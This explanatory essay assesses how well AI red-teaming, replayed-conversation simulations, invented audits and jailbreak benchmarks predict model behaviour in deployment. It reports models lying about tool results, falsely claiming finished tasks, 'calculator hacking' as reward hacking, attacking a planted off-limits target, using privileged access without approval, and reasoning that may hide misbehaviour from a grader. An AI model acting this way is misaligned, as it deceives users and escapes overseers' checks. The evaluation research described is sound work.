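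These figures measure how often people cheat, not whether the people who cheat in a test also cheat elsewhere. Levitt and List doubted that they do, citing a 1928 study in which cheating in one situation did not predict who would cheat in another. More recent experiments have found a link. Jan Potters and Jan Stoop deliberately overpaid people who had taken part in a laboratory cheating task, and found that those who seemed to have cheated were less likely to report the overpayment. Dai, Galeotti and Villeval found that fare-dodgers on public transport cheated more in an experimental game than passengers with tickets. Cohn and Maréchal found that a laboratory measure of cheating predicted pupils' misconduct at school.

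List also studied sellers in open-air markets who had secretly agreed to fix prices. Sellers cheated, by selling below the agreed price, more often when they did not know they were in an experiment than in controlled versions of the same trade. Among the 17 sellers he observed in both kinds of setting, a seller's behaviour in versions that resembled the market best predicted that seller's cheating, while behaviour in an abstract game predicted it poorly.

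So a test can pick out the more dishonest people and still give the wrong rate of dishonesty. This supports using red-team results to compare AI agents much more than using them to estimate how often an agent will cheat in deployment. The parallel is imperfect, because these experiments compare individuals from one population who face the same test, while AI developers may have trained their models differently for tests of this kind.

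### How often laboratory and field agree

Psychologists have found correlations of around 0.7 between laboratory and field effects, and there is a similar but smaller comparison in economics and politics. In *Assessing the Correspondence between Experimental Results Obtained in the Lab and Field*, Coppock and Green (2015) started from about 80 articles and kept 12 pairs of studies. Each pair had to compare laboratory and field explicitly, and both studies had to assign a treatment more or less at random. Most were about economic behaviour, such as effort, donations and bribery, and only a few were about politics. The rank correlation between laboratory and field effects was 0.73, and it usually stayed between 0.6 and 0.8 when they left out or duplicated some of the results.

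Coppock and Green warn against trusting this figure too much, and illustrate why with eight invented pairs of experiments. Across all eight, the correlation between laboratory and field results is 0.14. If researchers leave just two pairs unreported, it rises to 0.76. Researchers choose which comparisons to make and journals choose which to publish, so nobody knows how many pairs with conflicting results are missing. The choice of outcomes also matters. One real study measured 17 outcomes, of which Coppock and Green used one. Including all of them lowers the overall correlation to 0.56.

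Coppock and Green's selection of studies also explains part of the disagreement between Camerer and his opponents. They included only studies that measure the effect of a change made by an experimenter. They left out studies that measure a level, such as how generous people are, which trouble Levitt and List most. In one such study, students in Zurich could give experimental money to two university charities. Those who gave nothing to the charities in the following two years had given away more than half of their money in the laboratory. In *On the External Validity of Social Preference Games*, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez (2019) compared people's behaviour in several laboratory games with their behaviour in everyday situations and their own accounts of their past behaviour. Behaviour in the games explained both poorly.

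Laboratory results on peer effects at work have matched field results better. In 2015, Daniel Herbst and Alexandre Mas pooled studies of how much a worker's output changes when a colleague is more productive, and reported that laboratory and field estimates agreed closely. The experiments measured the response to a specific influence, a productive colleague, which can be present in both the laboratory and the workplace.

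Even within the laboratory, the choice of design can change a result substantially. *Don't Give Up on Lab Experiments* (List, 2026) cites a project that randomly assigned thousands of people to different experiments on whether competition affects moral behaviour. The true effects varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average sampling error. Other researchers examined 86 collections of studies and found that allowing for differences in population, design and analysis roughly doubled the margin of error, with population contributing least. The margin of error on a single red-team test usually covers only the chance variation among its own trials, so it probably understates how much the result could differ with another reasonable set of prompts.

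List, who did much to start the argument, uses this evidence to defend laboratory experiments. He objects to treating laboratory and field estimates as competing measurements of the same quantity when they measure different things.

### Two large gaps

Voters who read about a corrupt politician in a survey say they would punish him heavily. In 2020 Trevor Incerti pooled these survey experiments with field experiments in which researchers told real voters about corruption before an election. The effect on votes in the field experiments was close to zero.

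A survey respondent reads about a candidate's corruption, knows little else about him and loses nothing by condemning him. A real voter may never read a leaflet about it, may have heard the story already, or may prefer the candidate's party to the alternative. The survey may therefore measure disapproval correctly but predict votes poorly. A red-team prompt can likewise be a poor predictor of harm when it removes everything that would compete with the harmful request for the model's attention, or everything that would stop the user from acting on the reply.

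Research findings can also differ from results in practice when no laboratory is involved. Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos compared trials of "nudges", such as reminders and reworded letters, in academic journals with trials run by government nudge units in the United States. They reported in 2022 that the academic trials had much larger average effects, although both groups had tested nudges on real people in real settings. They attributed most of the difference to selective publication. Small trials produce some large effects by chance, and journals tend to publish those, while the units' records also included the disappointing trials.

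Red-team findings are selected in a similar way. Researchers publish jailbreaks that work on every model and the press covers them, but the many failed attempts go unreported. Before asking whether a striking result will hold in deployment, readers need to know how many attempts the testers made and whether they reported all of them.

### When the results carried over

Laboratory experiments in economics most reliably predicted the direction of an effect when the experimenter changed one thing and the same pressure also existed outside the laboratory. For example, local dealers supplied better cards to buyers who offered more, both in the laboratory and outside it.

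The size of effects carried over from the laboratory to the field in fewer cases, which include peer effects and Vernon Smith's trading experiments of the 1960s. Prices in Smith's experiments settled close to the level that economic theory predicts for a competitive market, and List later found the same in real card markets. Levitt and List's model would predict this, because haggling over a price has little moral component and traders want the same thing whether or not anyone is watching.

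Laboratory results failed to predict behaviour in the field when the laboratory setting caused the behaviour, as it seems to have done for the non-local dealers, or when the experimenter left out something present in the field. Such an omission can reverse a conclusion. Laboratory studies found that violent films arouse aggression, but people watching a film in a cinema are not out drinking or fighting, and Gordon Dahl and DellaVigna found that in the field this reduced violence by more than the arousal increased it. A test may also find no effect because it leaves out whatever produces the effect. In one laboratory experiment, announcing a large initial donation did little to increase other people's gifts, but the same method worked well in an appeal to 3,000 supporters of the Sierra Club of Canada.

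List's step-by-step method can help locate such omissions. An AI developer could start with an artificial prompt and add the product's instructions, then a realistic history, then real tools, measuring the failure rate after each change. If the rate hardly changes, the artificial prompt was probably good enough for testing that failure. A sharp change at one step means that future tests need to include the feature added there.

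## OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5 models: difficult prompts against replayed conversations

An AI developer can test a model, release the same model to millions of people, and then count its failures, whereas psychologists and economists usually have to compare a laboratory study of one group of people with a field study of another. OpenAI did this with its GPT-5 models. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of predicting how often ChatGPT would misbehave after each new release. The first used a set of difficult prompts that already informed OpenAI's launch decisions. The second, deployment simulation, replays past real conversations and lets an unreleased model write the next reply.

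### From old conversations to a forecast

GPT-5.4 replaced GPT-5.2 in March 2026. To predict how GPT-5.4 would behave, the researchers drew messages at random from people's conversations with GPT-5.2 and removed everything after each chosen message. GPT-5.4 then wrote the next reply in a set-up that imitated the real product.

An automated audit searched these replies for previously unrecorded kinds of misbehaviour, which the researchers could add to their list of known ones. They then wrote grading instructions for each kind and froze them. A language model graded every reply, and the share it marked as misbehaviour became the forecast. After GPT-5.4's release, the researchers ran the same grader on its real conversations and compared the resulting rate with the forecast.

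This is close to Brunswik's representative design, with ordinary ChatGPT conversations as the target ecology.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. Each forecast required conversations from an earlier model, so the researchers could forecast only the last three releases. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, which gave 60 forecasts. Eleven categories cover content that the model should not produce, such as hate speech or help with violent crime. The other nine mostly cover misconduct, such as inventing web search results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

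Most of this misbehaviour is rare. The graders found disallowed sexual content in about 110 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies, and unsafe help with self-harm in fewer than four.

The sample excluded users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and API traffic. The rates therefore describe only part of how people use these models. They also depend on the graders. If a grader misses a subtle form of deception in both the simulated and the real replies, the forecast will look accurate.

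### Prompts chosen because models failed on them

OpenAI calls its older test set Challenging Prompts. The company created it after its models became nearly perfect on an earlier set, which OpenAI said no longer gave a useful signal of small changes in safety. OpenAI selected the prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. In its system card for GPT-5.4, the company warned that error rates on these prompts do not represent average production traffic.

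The prompts therefore avoid one fault that Kaur found in well-known test sets, which is wording that differs from what users type. If they fail to predict deployment, the cause must be something else, most obviously how OpenAI selected them. Williams and colleagues reasonably treat them as a strong baseline for their own method. Invented prompts might predict worse, but the study did not use any to forecast rates.

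Challenging Prompts cover nine of the 20 categories, and all nine are disallowed content. Across three releases, that gives 27 cases for testing whether each method predicted if real failures would become more or less common. The researchers focused on the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12, and Challenging Prompts did so in seven.

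That gap is smaller than it looks. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts concern extremism, where every model had a failure rate of zero on the test. The test therefore predicted no change at each release, which the researchers counted as wrong. In the ten cases where the test score changed, it changed in the right direction seven times.

| Comparisons | Simulation correct | Challenging Prompts correct |
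| --- | --- | --- |
| Real rate changed at least 1.5-fold | 12 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| The same, without extremism | 9 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| Real rate changed less than 1.5-fold | 8 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| All | 20 of 27 | 16 of 27 |
| All, without extremism | 17 of 24 | 16 of 24 |
| GPT-5.4 only | 7 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Whether a tie should count as a miss depends on the question. A test that always shows zero doesn't help a developer who wants to know whether extremist content will become more common, and the real rate rose at two of the three releases. But the ties aren't evidence that a change in the test score is misleading, because this part of the test had become too easy to detect any change.

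The extremism results are also weak evidence for simulation. It predicted the direction of change correctly all three times, but its estimates moved by only about half a reply per 100,000 each time. GPT-5.1's real rate was 2 per 100,000, or around four replies in a sample of 200,000. With numbers this small, luck probably played a part in the correct predictions.

When the real rate changed only a little, neither method predicted the direction much better than a coin toss. Mitchell found something similar in psychology, where small laboratory effects were the most likely to reverse in the field. Some of the small changes in the real rate may be only sampling error, which no method could have predicted. The two methods predicted direction equally well for GPT-5.4, the only release for which the researchers made their forecasts before seeing the outcome.

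In these figures, simulation predicted the direction of large changes better than Challenging Prompts did, but there were few such changes. Guessing by coin toss would get at least seven out of ten directions right about one time in six, so the record of Challenging Prompts doesn't establish whether they have any predictive value.

### Test failures up, real failures down

The most troubling results for Challenging Prompts concern "violent wrongdoing", meaning compliance with requests for help with violent harm or related crimes. At all three releases, the test score moved in the opposite direction from the real rate.

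| Release | Failures on Challenging Prompts | Real failures per 100,000 replies | Simulated failures per 100,000 replies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 | 26.1 to 14.3 |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | 4.1% to 2.1% | 19.7 to 24.9 | 14.8 to 6.2 |
| GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 | 2.1% to 2.9% | 24.9 to 15.9 | 26.2 to 15.9 |

On difficult test prompts, GPT-5.1 was more than twice as likely as its predecessor to help with violence, but graders found that such help became 44% less common in deployment. Simulation with replayed conversations correctly predicted the decrease, though its forecast for the next release was wrong.

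Both measurements can be correct, because a model can get worse on a few difficult requests while improving on the many easier ones. Suppose that ten in every 100,000 messages are as hard as those in the test. If the failure rate on those ten rises from 1.8% to 4.1%, the expected number of failures rises from 0.18 to 0.41. That adds 0.23 failures per 100,000 replies, while the total fell by more than 15.

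Judging by the published figures, most real failures probably occurred on requests unlike the test prompts. If every real failure had come from requests like those in the test, such requests would have made up about 2% of messages to GPT-5 and about 0.5% to GPT-5.1. People would have had to start sending them only a quarter as often within a few months, which seems unlikely.

Chance may explain some of the disagreement, since the test scores changed by only one or two percentage points. Grading errors can also affect scores. For example, GPT-5.5 seemed to do worse than GPT-5.4 on the hate prompts, but OpenAI traced this to requests to translate offensive text, which its rules allow. Still, a developer has to decide whether to release a model using the scores it has, and for violent wrongdoing those scores predicted the wrong direction of change all three times.

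### Predicting how often

To turn a failure rate on difficult prompts into an estimate of the real one, Williams and colleagues looked at how test scores and real rates had moved together for earlier models. For each category, they fitted the line

log(real rate) = α × log(test failure rate) + β

to the results for GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and then used GPT-5.4's test score to read off a prediction. This is a fragile procedure, because three points are very few for a line with two adjustable numbers. In the case of violent wrongdoing, the line slopes downwards, so a worse test score leads to a prediction of fewer real failures.

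Simulation needs no such conversion, because its failure rate is already an estimate of the real one. It did better than the fitted Challenging Prompts in six of the nine categories. Challenging Prompts did better for harassment, self-harm and graphic depictions of violence.

The worst estimate from Challenging Prompts was for "non-violent wrongdoing", which means helping with illegal acts such as fraud. GPT-5.2 failed on 7.7% of the test prompts in this category and GPT-5.4 on none, so the fitted line predicted that real failures would fall to 0.7 per 100,000 replies. In real use, GPT-5.4 failed nearly as often as GPT-5.2, at a rate of 11.4 compared with 13.2. Simulation was closer, predicting 12.0.

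Across all 60 forecasts, simulated and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI's summary of the research, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the real rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or about 6.7 in 100,000.

The correlation is less impressive than it sounds, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always much more common than others. GPT-5.4 presented made-up facts as true about 70 times as often as it produced extremist content, and GPT-5.2 had also done the first far more often than the second. A forecaster who repeated the previous model's rates would therefore get a high correlation too. The simulated forecasts have a correlation of about 0.88 with GPT-5.4's published rates, and GPT-5.2's rates have a correlation of about 0.87 with them.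 Correlations between laboratory and field results in psychology have the same weakness.

The researchers had anticipated this problem and had declared in advance that they would compare simulation with the assumption that nothing would change. Their score for a forecast *p*, when *K* of *N* real replies turned out to be bad, was

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*

A lower score is better, and the score gets much worse when a forecaster calls something very rare and it turns out to be common. By this measure, simulation did better than "same as last time" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

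A few of the forecasts show why. All rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

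Lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing what a tool returned, became three times as common, and simulation predicted the new rate to within 5%. Simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became somewhat more common.

Williams and colleagues point out that simulation did better where it mattered most. It was closer than the old rate in eight of the 11 categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only three of the other nine. This defence is weaker than it seems, because nobody knows before a release which rates will change. Selecting categories by how much they changed also guarantees that the old rate will be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one of them. Still, a developer has good reason to care more about large changes. A forecast that assumes no change is often accurate, but it can never predict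 that a new model will be worse.

### Forecasts that changed after the release

Researchers often preregister predictions, which means publishing them and the scoring method before seeing the results, so that they can't adjust either to fit. Williams and colleagues preregistered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

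After seeing the outcomes, the researchers found two mistakes in their registered figures, both of which had favoured simulation. One was in the Challenging Prompts estimates, and correcting it improved them. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7.

The March forecasts beat Challenging Prompts in seven of nine categories, but the difference in average score was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.13). The April forecasts beat Challenging Prompts in eight of nine (*p* = 0.006). After the corrections, the forecasts did so in six of nine (*p* = 0.047), and the researchers caution against treating this last result as confirmation of their hypothesis. No version was significantly better than "same as last time".

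The researchers deserve credit for publishing all three versions, including corrections that weakened their own case. But only the March forecasts show what OpenAI could have known when it released the model, and they are suggestive evidence at best. The advantage of replayed conversations over Challenging Prompts is plausible, because there is a clear reason to expect it and it appeared in every version, but its size is uncertain.

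### Calculator hacking

The largest error in the GPT-5.4 forecasts was for a behaviour OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while acting as if it had searched for information. This is a form of reward hacking, where a model learns to score highly in training without doing what its developers wanted.

Calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1, is the best evidence that replayed conversations can reveal an unexpected problem. The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release, ran their audit using conversations with GPT-5, and found the behaviour. The old conversations did not need to include examples of it, only the ordinary requests that triggered it. A red team would have had to imagine the behaviour before writing a prompt to test for it.

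This is only one success, it involved a fairly common behaviour, and the researchers already knew what they hoped to find. Two releases later, the same method predicted that GPT-5.4 would show the behaviour in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. A developer who relied on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared, when it was three times as common as in GPT-5.2.

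The researchers considered two explanations for what had gone wrong. People might have used GPT-5.4 differently from GPT-5.2, or the simulated environment might have differed from the real product. To test the second, they replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the users' messages were then the same as in deployment, so any remaining difference had to come from the simulation or from chance.

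Most of the large errors came from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies through different software from the real product's. They have since corrected this.

Realistic prompts do not seem to be enough for accurate forecasts. Every message in the simulation came from a real user, but one forecast was still wrong by a factor of 21 because of the technical set-up around the model. Economists similarly found that changing the task altered people's behaviour more than changing the location did. To forecast calculator hacking, a tester would have to reproduce the browser tool faithfully, since the behaviour consists of misusing it.

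The changing mix of conversations also mattered, though less. For a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more from week to week with the same model than between one model and the next. Some of this weekly variation came from changes to the instructions OpenAI gives the model. Williams and colleagues had sampled conversations from a long period and now think that using only the most recent ones would have been better.

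### Harms too rare to appear in the sample

Simulation can find only failures that occur in the conversations it replays. OpenAI says the simulations in these experiments could not be expected to measure anything rarer than one message in 200,000. In the researchers' example, a catastrophic failure happens once in ten million conversations. A simulation of one million conversations would have about a 10% chance of including a case, though the failure could still happen often at ChatGPT's scale.

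OpenAI therefore describes simulation as an addition to red-teaming. A random sample is good for measuring common failures, but adversarial testing is better for rare and severe ones. Researchers have proposed estimating the rates of rare failures by oversampling risky situations and then correcting for the oversampling, but this study did not do so.

Even with more data, replayed conversations cannot show how people will use an ability that only the new model has, or how attackers will adapt, because people wrote the messages to the old model. Someone who gives up on jailbreaking GPT-5.2, for example, might try again when GPT-5.4 comes out and find a method that works, but a replay would include only the old attempts.

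Each simulation also stops after one reply. In early experiments, longer simulated conversations did not noticeably improve the estimates, though that result applies only to these 20 categories. Like most red-team tests, the method does not measure the damage a bad reply causes.

### Replaying the work of agents

Agents are harder to replay than chatbots. A coding agent may use its tools hundreds of times in one task, and each result depends on the state of files and servers at that moment. Recreating that state exactly is often impossible. Running an unreleased agent on the real systems could cause the damage that the test is meant to predict.

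Williams and colleagues instead had a second language model simulate the tools. When the agent runs a command, this model writes what the computer would have returned. They tried it on roughly 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent.

A model without extra information produces unconvincing results, so the researchers gave the simulator four aids. It could see what had happened in the original task, so it could return the same result if the new agent ran the same command. It had a copy of the code as it was at the time and could run commands there that didn't need outside access. It could look up how tools had responded in other conversations. It also had read-only access to some network services.

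The researchers checked the result with a discriminator test. They showed a third model the beginning of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it which was real. If the simulation were perfect, the model would pick the simulated version half the time. It did so in 11.6% of cases without the aids and 49.5% with all four.

That is a large improvement, but it shows only that one model could not tell the difference. The discriminator and the tool simulator were both versions of GPT-5.4, so they might miss the same signs, which a more capable model could notice. Better evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's tasks with GPT-5.4 itself, which produced misconduct at close to the real rates. The researchers also forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but did not report what happened when employees used it.

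OpenAI has since used this method for a more capable model. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that in a replay of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also ran an artificial test using some of the hardest problems from a set of hacking exercises, and planted an easier, off-limits target in the surrounding test system. With the usual safeguards against hacking turned off, Sol attacked the planted target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none.

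Astra did better on both tests. The replay indicated that serious misbehaviour had fallen by about half and that Astra still sometimes overreached, for example by using privileged access without clear approval. Somebody who saw only the invented test, where the result was zero, might conclude that the problem had gone away. OpenAI says that the zero is limited evidence about other tasks.

The replay's grader judged misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning, and Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information there. Some of the 53% reduction could therefore reflect misbehaviour that the grader failed to detect.

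### Results from later ChatGPT releases

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) reports both kinds of test for ChatGPT, and they pointed to changes in different categories. On Challenging Prompts, the new models did about as well as earlier ones except on gore. Simulation predicted that disallowed sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies and that bad responses on mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. OpenAI used a lenient statistical threshold and did not correct for testing many categories, so either predicted change could be due to chance.

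The simulation had improved. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5's conversations with GPT-5.5, the median error was only 1.2-fold. But the company had changed the system so much that it could not fairly check its published forecasts for GPT-5.5 against the outcome. Forecasting loses much of its benefit if outsiders cannot see whether the developer was right. OpenAI could avoid this problem by keeping an old version of the system to score old forecasts.

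Test results and live results also disagreed for an August update to GPT-5.6. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, reports a test in which simulated users hold long, difficult conversations with the model. Unsafe replies about self-harm rose from 3.3% with the previous ChatGPT model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. Experiments with the live product showed no such increase, and OpenAI said it would investigate the difference.

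The test may have exaggerated the problem, or the live experiments may have been too small to detect it. In the GPT-5 study, about four or five replies in 100,000 gave unsafe help with self-harm. At that rate, a live experiment covering 20,000 replies would contain about one such failure on average, or about three if the rate tripled. OpenAI does not give the size of its experiments, so their reassuring result is hard to interpret.

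### Old public conversations as a substitute

Only OpenAI can replay ChatGPT's private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) asked whether outsiders could use public conversations instead. They used WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024. Its creators gave free ChatGPT access to people who agreed to have their conversations published.

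There were good reasons to expect forecasts from the replayed conversations to fail. The conversations were two to three years old, and people who know that strangers will read their messages may avoid sensitive subjects. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% contained only a greeting.

Sheahan and Carroll had five OpenAI models write new final replies to about 100,000 of these conversations, and compared the failure rates with those in production. The estimates were useful but rough. Their correlation with the production rates was 0.65, and 95% were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. GPT-5.1's rate of calculator hacking in the new replies was similar to its rate in production, even though nobody had seen the behaviour when people wrote these messages.

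Williams and colleagues directly compared forecasts based on WildChat with forecasts based on recent private conversations. The average error was 2.44-fold with WildChat and 1.75-fold with the private conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would do better in a category, they were right 63.9% of the time, which is better than guessing but too unreliable for choosing between two similar models.

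Forecasts from WildChat were much worse for the six categories most closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools or falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report that errors in these categories were about 37 times larger than in the others. A few extreme misses may account for much of this figure, because the reported average error across all eight misconduct categories, including these six, was only 3.6-fold. Larger errors in these categories make sense because WildChat consists mostly of short chats with models that had few tools, so it contains few situations in which an agent could misbehave.

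Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because developers don't usually let them read a model's full reasoning. Hiding the reasoning from the grader raised the average error for misconduct from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold. The effect was largest for replies that conceal the model's uncertainty, which a grader can't recognize without knowing how uncertain the model was.

### Invented audits and ordinary chats give the same ranking

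Sheahan and Carroll's most surprising result concerns Petri, a testing tool from Anthropic that uses entirely invented scenarios. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) explains how it works. A tester gives one language model, the auditor, a short description of the behaviour to look for. The auditor invents a situation and plays every part except that of the model under test. It writes the user's messages and makes up tools and their results, adapting as the conversation develops. A third model, the judge, then reads the whole conversation and scores the extent to which the behaviour appeared.

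Anthropic designed Petri to find scenarios that lead a model into serious misconduct, such as deceiving users or undermining human oversight. Researchers have since extended it to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. This is harder to do with an invented test, and *Audit tools of the trade* reports that the results can depend on what background material the auditor receives.

Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat conversations to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to judge whether each reply contained anything misaligned. Published Petri scores existed for 11 of these models. For those 11, the WildChat and Petri rankings had a rank correlation of 0.973 and agreed on the order of 53 of the 55 possible pairs.

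Short, mostly innocent chats surprisingly rank models in the same way as elaborate scenarios about deception and sabotage. Sheahan and Carroll offer two explanations and do not choose between them. Models may differ in a general tendency to behave well, which affects both their everyday replies and their conduct when the stakes are high. If so, we can learn something about one by testing the other. Alternatively, Petri's overall score may depend largely on ordinary faults, such as making things up or agreeing too readily to requests. Both tests would then be measuring everyday quality, and we could learn little about serious misconduct from their agreement.

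The less exciting explanation seems more likely. An overall score adds together many behaviours, so common faults usually affect it more than rare ones. WildChat also gives a model almost no opportunity for sabotage, so it must measure something that shows up in ordinary conversation.

The models' ages may also explain part of the agreement, because newer models did better on both tests. If newer models are better at nearly everything, any two reasonable tests will rank old and new models in much the same order, even if the tests measure unrelated things. Comparing models released at about the same time would help rule this out, as would comparing WildChat results with Petri's separate scores for deception or undermining oversight instead of its total score.

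The judging may also be biased, because an OpenAI model might score replies from other OpenAI models more favorably, since they have similar rules. Sheahan and Carroll repeated the WildChat ranking with o3 as the judge and found almost no change, but o3 is also an OpenAI model. The agreement with Petri is better evidence against a large bias, because researchers at Anthropic produced the Petri scores.

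More importantly, this agreement is between two tests. Sheahan and Carroll had no production records from the other companies, so they could not check whether either ranking matched what those companies' users experienced. Such records exist for OpenAI's models, and there, predictions from WildChat were right about which of two models was better in a given category only 64% of the time. That is harder than ranking models by an overall score, because it involves comparing successive versions from one company on rare failures. Even so, it is the only part of this evidence that compares the rankings with deployment, and the match was far weaker than between the two tests.

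## Jailbreak benchmarks: what a failure or a clean result shows

Outsiders who can't replay a developer's private conversations often test models with public lists of harmful requests, known as jailbreak benchmarks. Two of the best known, AdvBench (2023) and HarmBench (2024), are old for this field, but researchers still use them. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and found that AdvBench was the most reused dataset. *Towards Identification and Intervention of Safety-Critical Parameters in Large Language Models* (2026) uses both lists as safety tests.

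### Who wrote the prompts, and what counts as success

Zou, Wang and colleagues introduced AdvBench in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023) to measure a new jailbreaking method. They wrote 50 harmful instructions by hand, then repeatedly showed five of them to an uncensored language model and had it write ten more, until they had about 500 (the published file has 520). Most are blunt orders, such as to write a tutorial on identity theft. An attack counts as successful if the model makes a reasonable attempt to comply.

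Because Zou and colleagues wanted to test attacks, they chose requests that most models already refused. Without any jailbreak, GPT-3.5 complied with only 1.8% of the requests, and two early Claude models complied with none. A newer model that refuses every request without a jailbreak therefore does no better than those Claude models did in 2023.

For *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 condense the usage policies of four AI companies into one summary, then wrote 510 harmful requests by hand, using the summary as a guide. Of these, 400 are text only and 110 include an image. A hundred of the text requests come with background material, such as a profile of a voter whom the model is asked to mislead about an election.

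Background material makes a request harder to answer with a search engine. One of the researchers searched Google for answers to 20 AdvBench requests and easily found answers to half. The researcher found none for 20 HarmBench requests that include background material. Many failures on AdvBench would therefore give a user little that isn't already on the web.

Mazeika and colleagues trained a version of Llama 2 to be HarmBench's main grader. The grader counts an attack as successful if the tested model clearly tried to comply, even if, for example, the malicious code it wrote would not run. They chose this rule to separate a model's willingness to help from its competence, so the score measures whether a model refuses harmful requests and is a poor guide to how much damage its answers would do.

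### When two success rates can be compared

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) sets two conditions for comparing attack success rates. Both rates must estimate the same kind of quantity, and each must estimate it accurately. The paper's analogy is a medical trial that compares three-year survival on one treatment with two-year survival on another.

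One study reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreaking method and 31% for an older one. But the researchers generated 392 replies per request with their own method and picked the most harmful, while the older method got only one reply per request. If each reply independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful reply in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%.

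Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 requests from another study and ran each one 50 times on Llama 2, with no jailbreak but with the model's randomness turned up. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as harmful. The best jailbreak in the original study had scored 88%, though with a different grader. Counting the worst of 50 replies can help predict what happens in deployment when someone keeps trying, while a rate based on one reply is useful for users who ask only once.

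Even when two rates measure the same thing, the prompts may not match the harm the testers have in mind. The 160 requests cover 16 kinds of conduct that AI companies prohibit, with ten requests for each. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the ten on political activities and judged that complying would clearly violate OpenAI's policy for one request, would be borderline for seven, and would be clearly acceptable for two. The original study had reported success rates of over 80% in this category on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and treated them as failures to enforce the policy. Another category included a request for tips on using adult dating apps, which a safe model can answer.

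Graders can also distort a comparison by making different errors on different models. On average, the measured rate is

measured rate = *c* × *f* + *w* × (1 − *f*)

where *f* is the true failure rate, *c* is the share of real failures the grader catches, and *w* is the share of safe replies it wrongly flags. In one example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two models each fail half the time, and the grader is right about 80% of each model's replies. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. This happens if the grader catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its safe replies, while the figures for the second model are 90% and 30%.

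False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. If a model fails once in 1,000 replies and the grader wrongly flags one safe reply in 100, the measured failure rate will be about 1.1%, and roughly 90% of the flagged replies will be safe.

### Eight graders, one set of replies

Wan and colleagues found that only five of the 76 papers developed their own definition of what counts as harmful, and 23 gave none. Most of the others took a definition from earlier work or left the decision to the grading software.

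To see how much this matters, they ran one jailbreak on Llama 2 and Llama 3 with all 520 AdvBench requests, then had eight graders from the literature mark the same 1,040 replies. One of the researchers also marked them by hand. These are some of the resulting attack success rates:

| Grader | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researcher, by hand | 4.2% | 5.0% |
| Search for refusal phrases | 6.7% | 6.3% |
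| HarmBench's grader | 4.4% | 1.9% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 3.5% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o with written criteria, yes or no | 4.4% | 4.6% |

A paper could report that Llama 3 was safer than Llama 2 if it used HarmBench's grader, or less safe if it used OpenAI's tool. HarmBench's grader missed many of Llama 3's replies to requests for fake news and fake reviews. OpenAI's tool flagged many refusals, mostly of requests about bombs and other weapons. With HarmBench's grader, the difference between the models was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but papers do not always make that correction.

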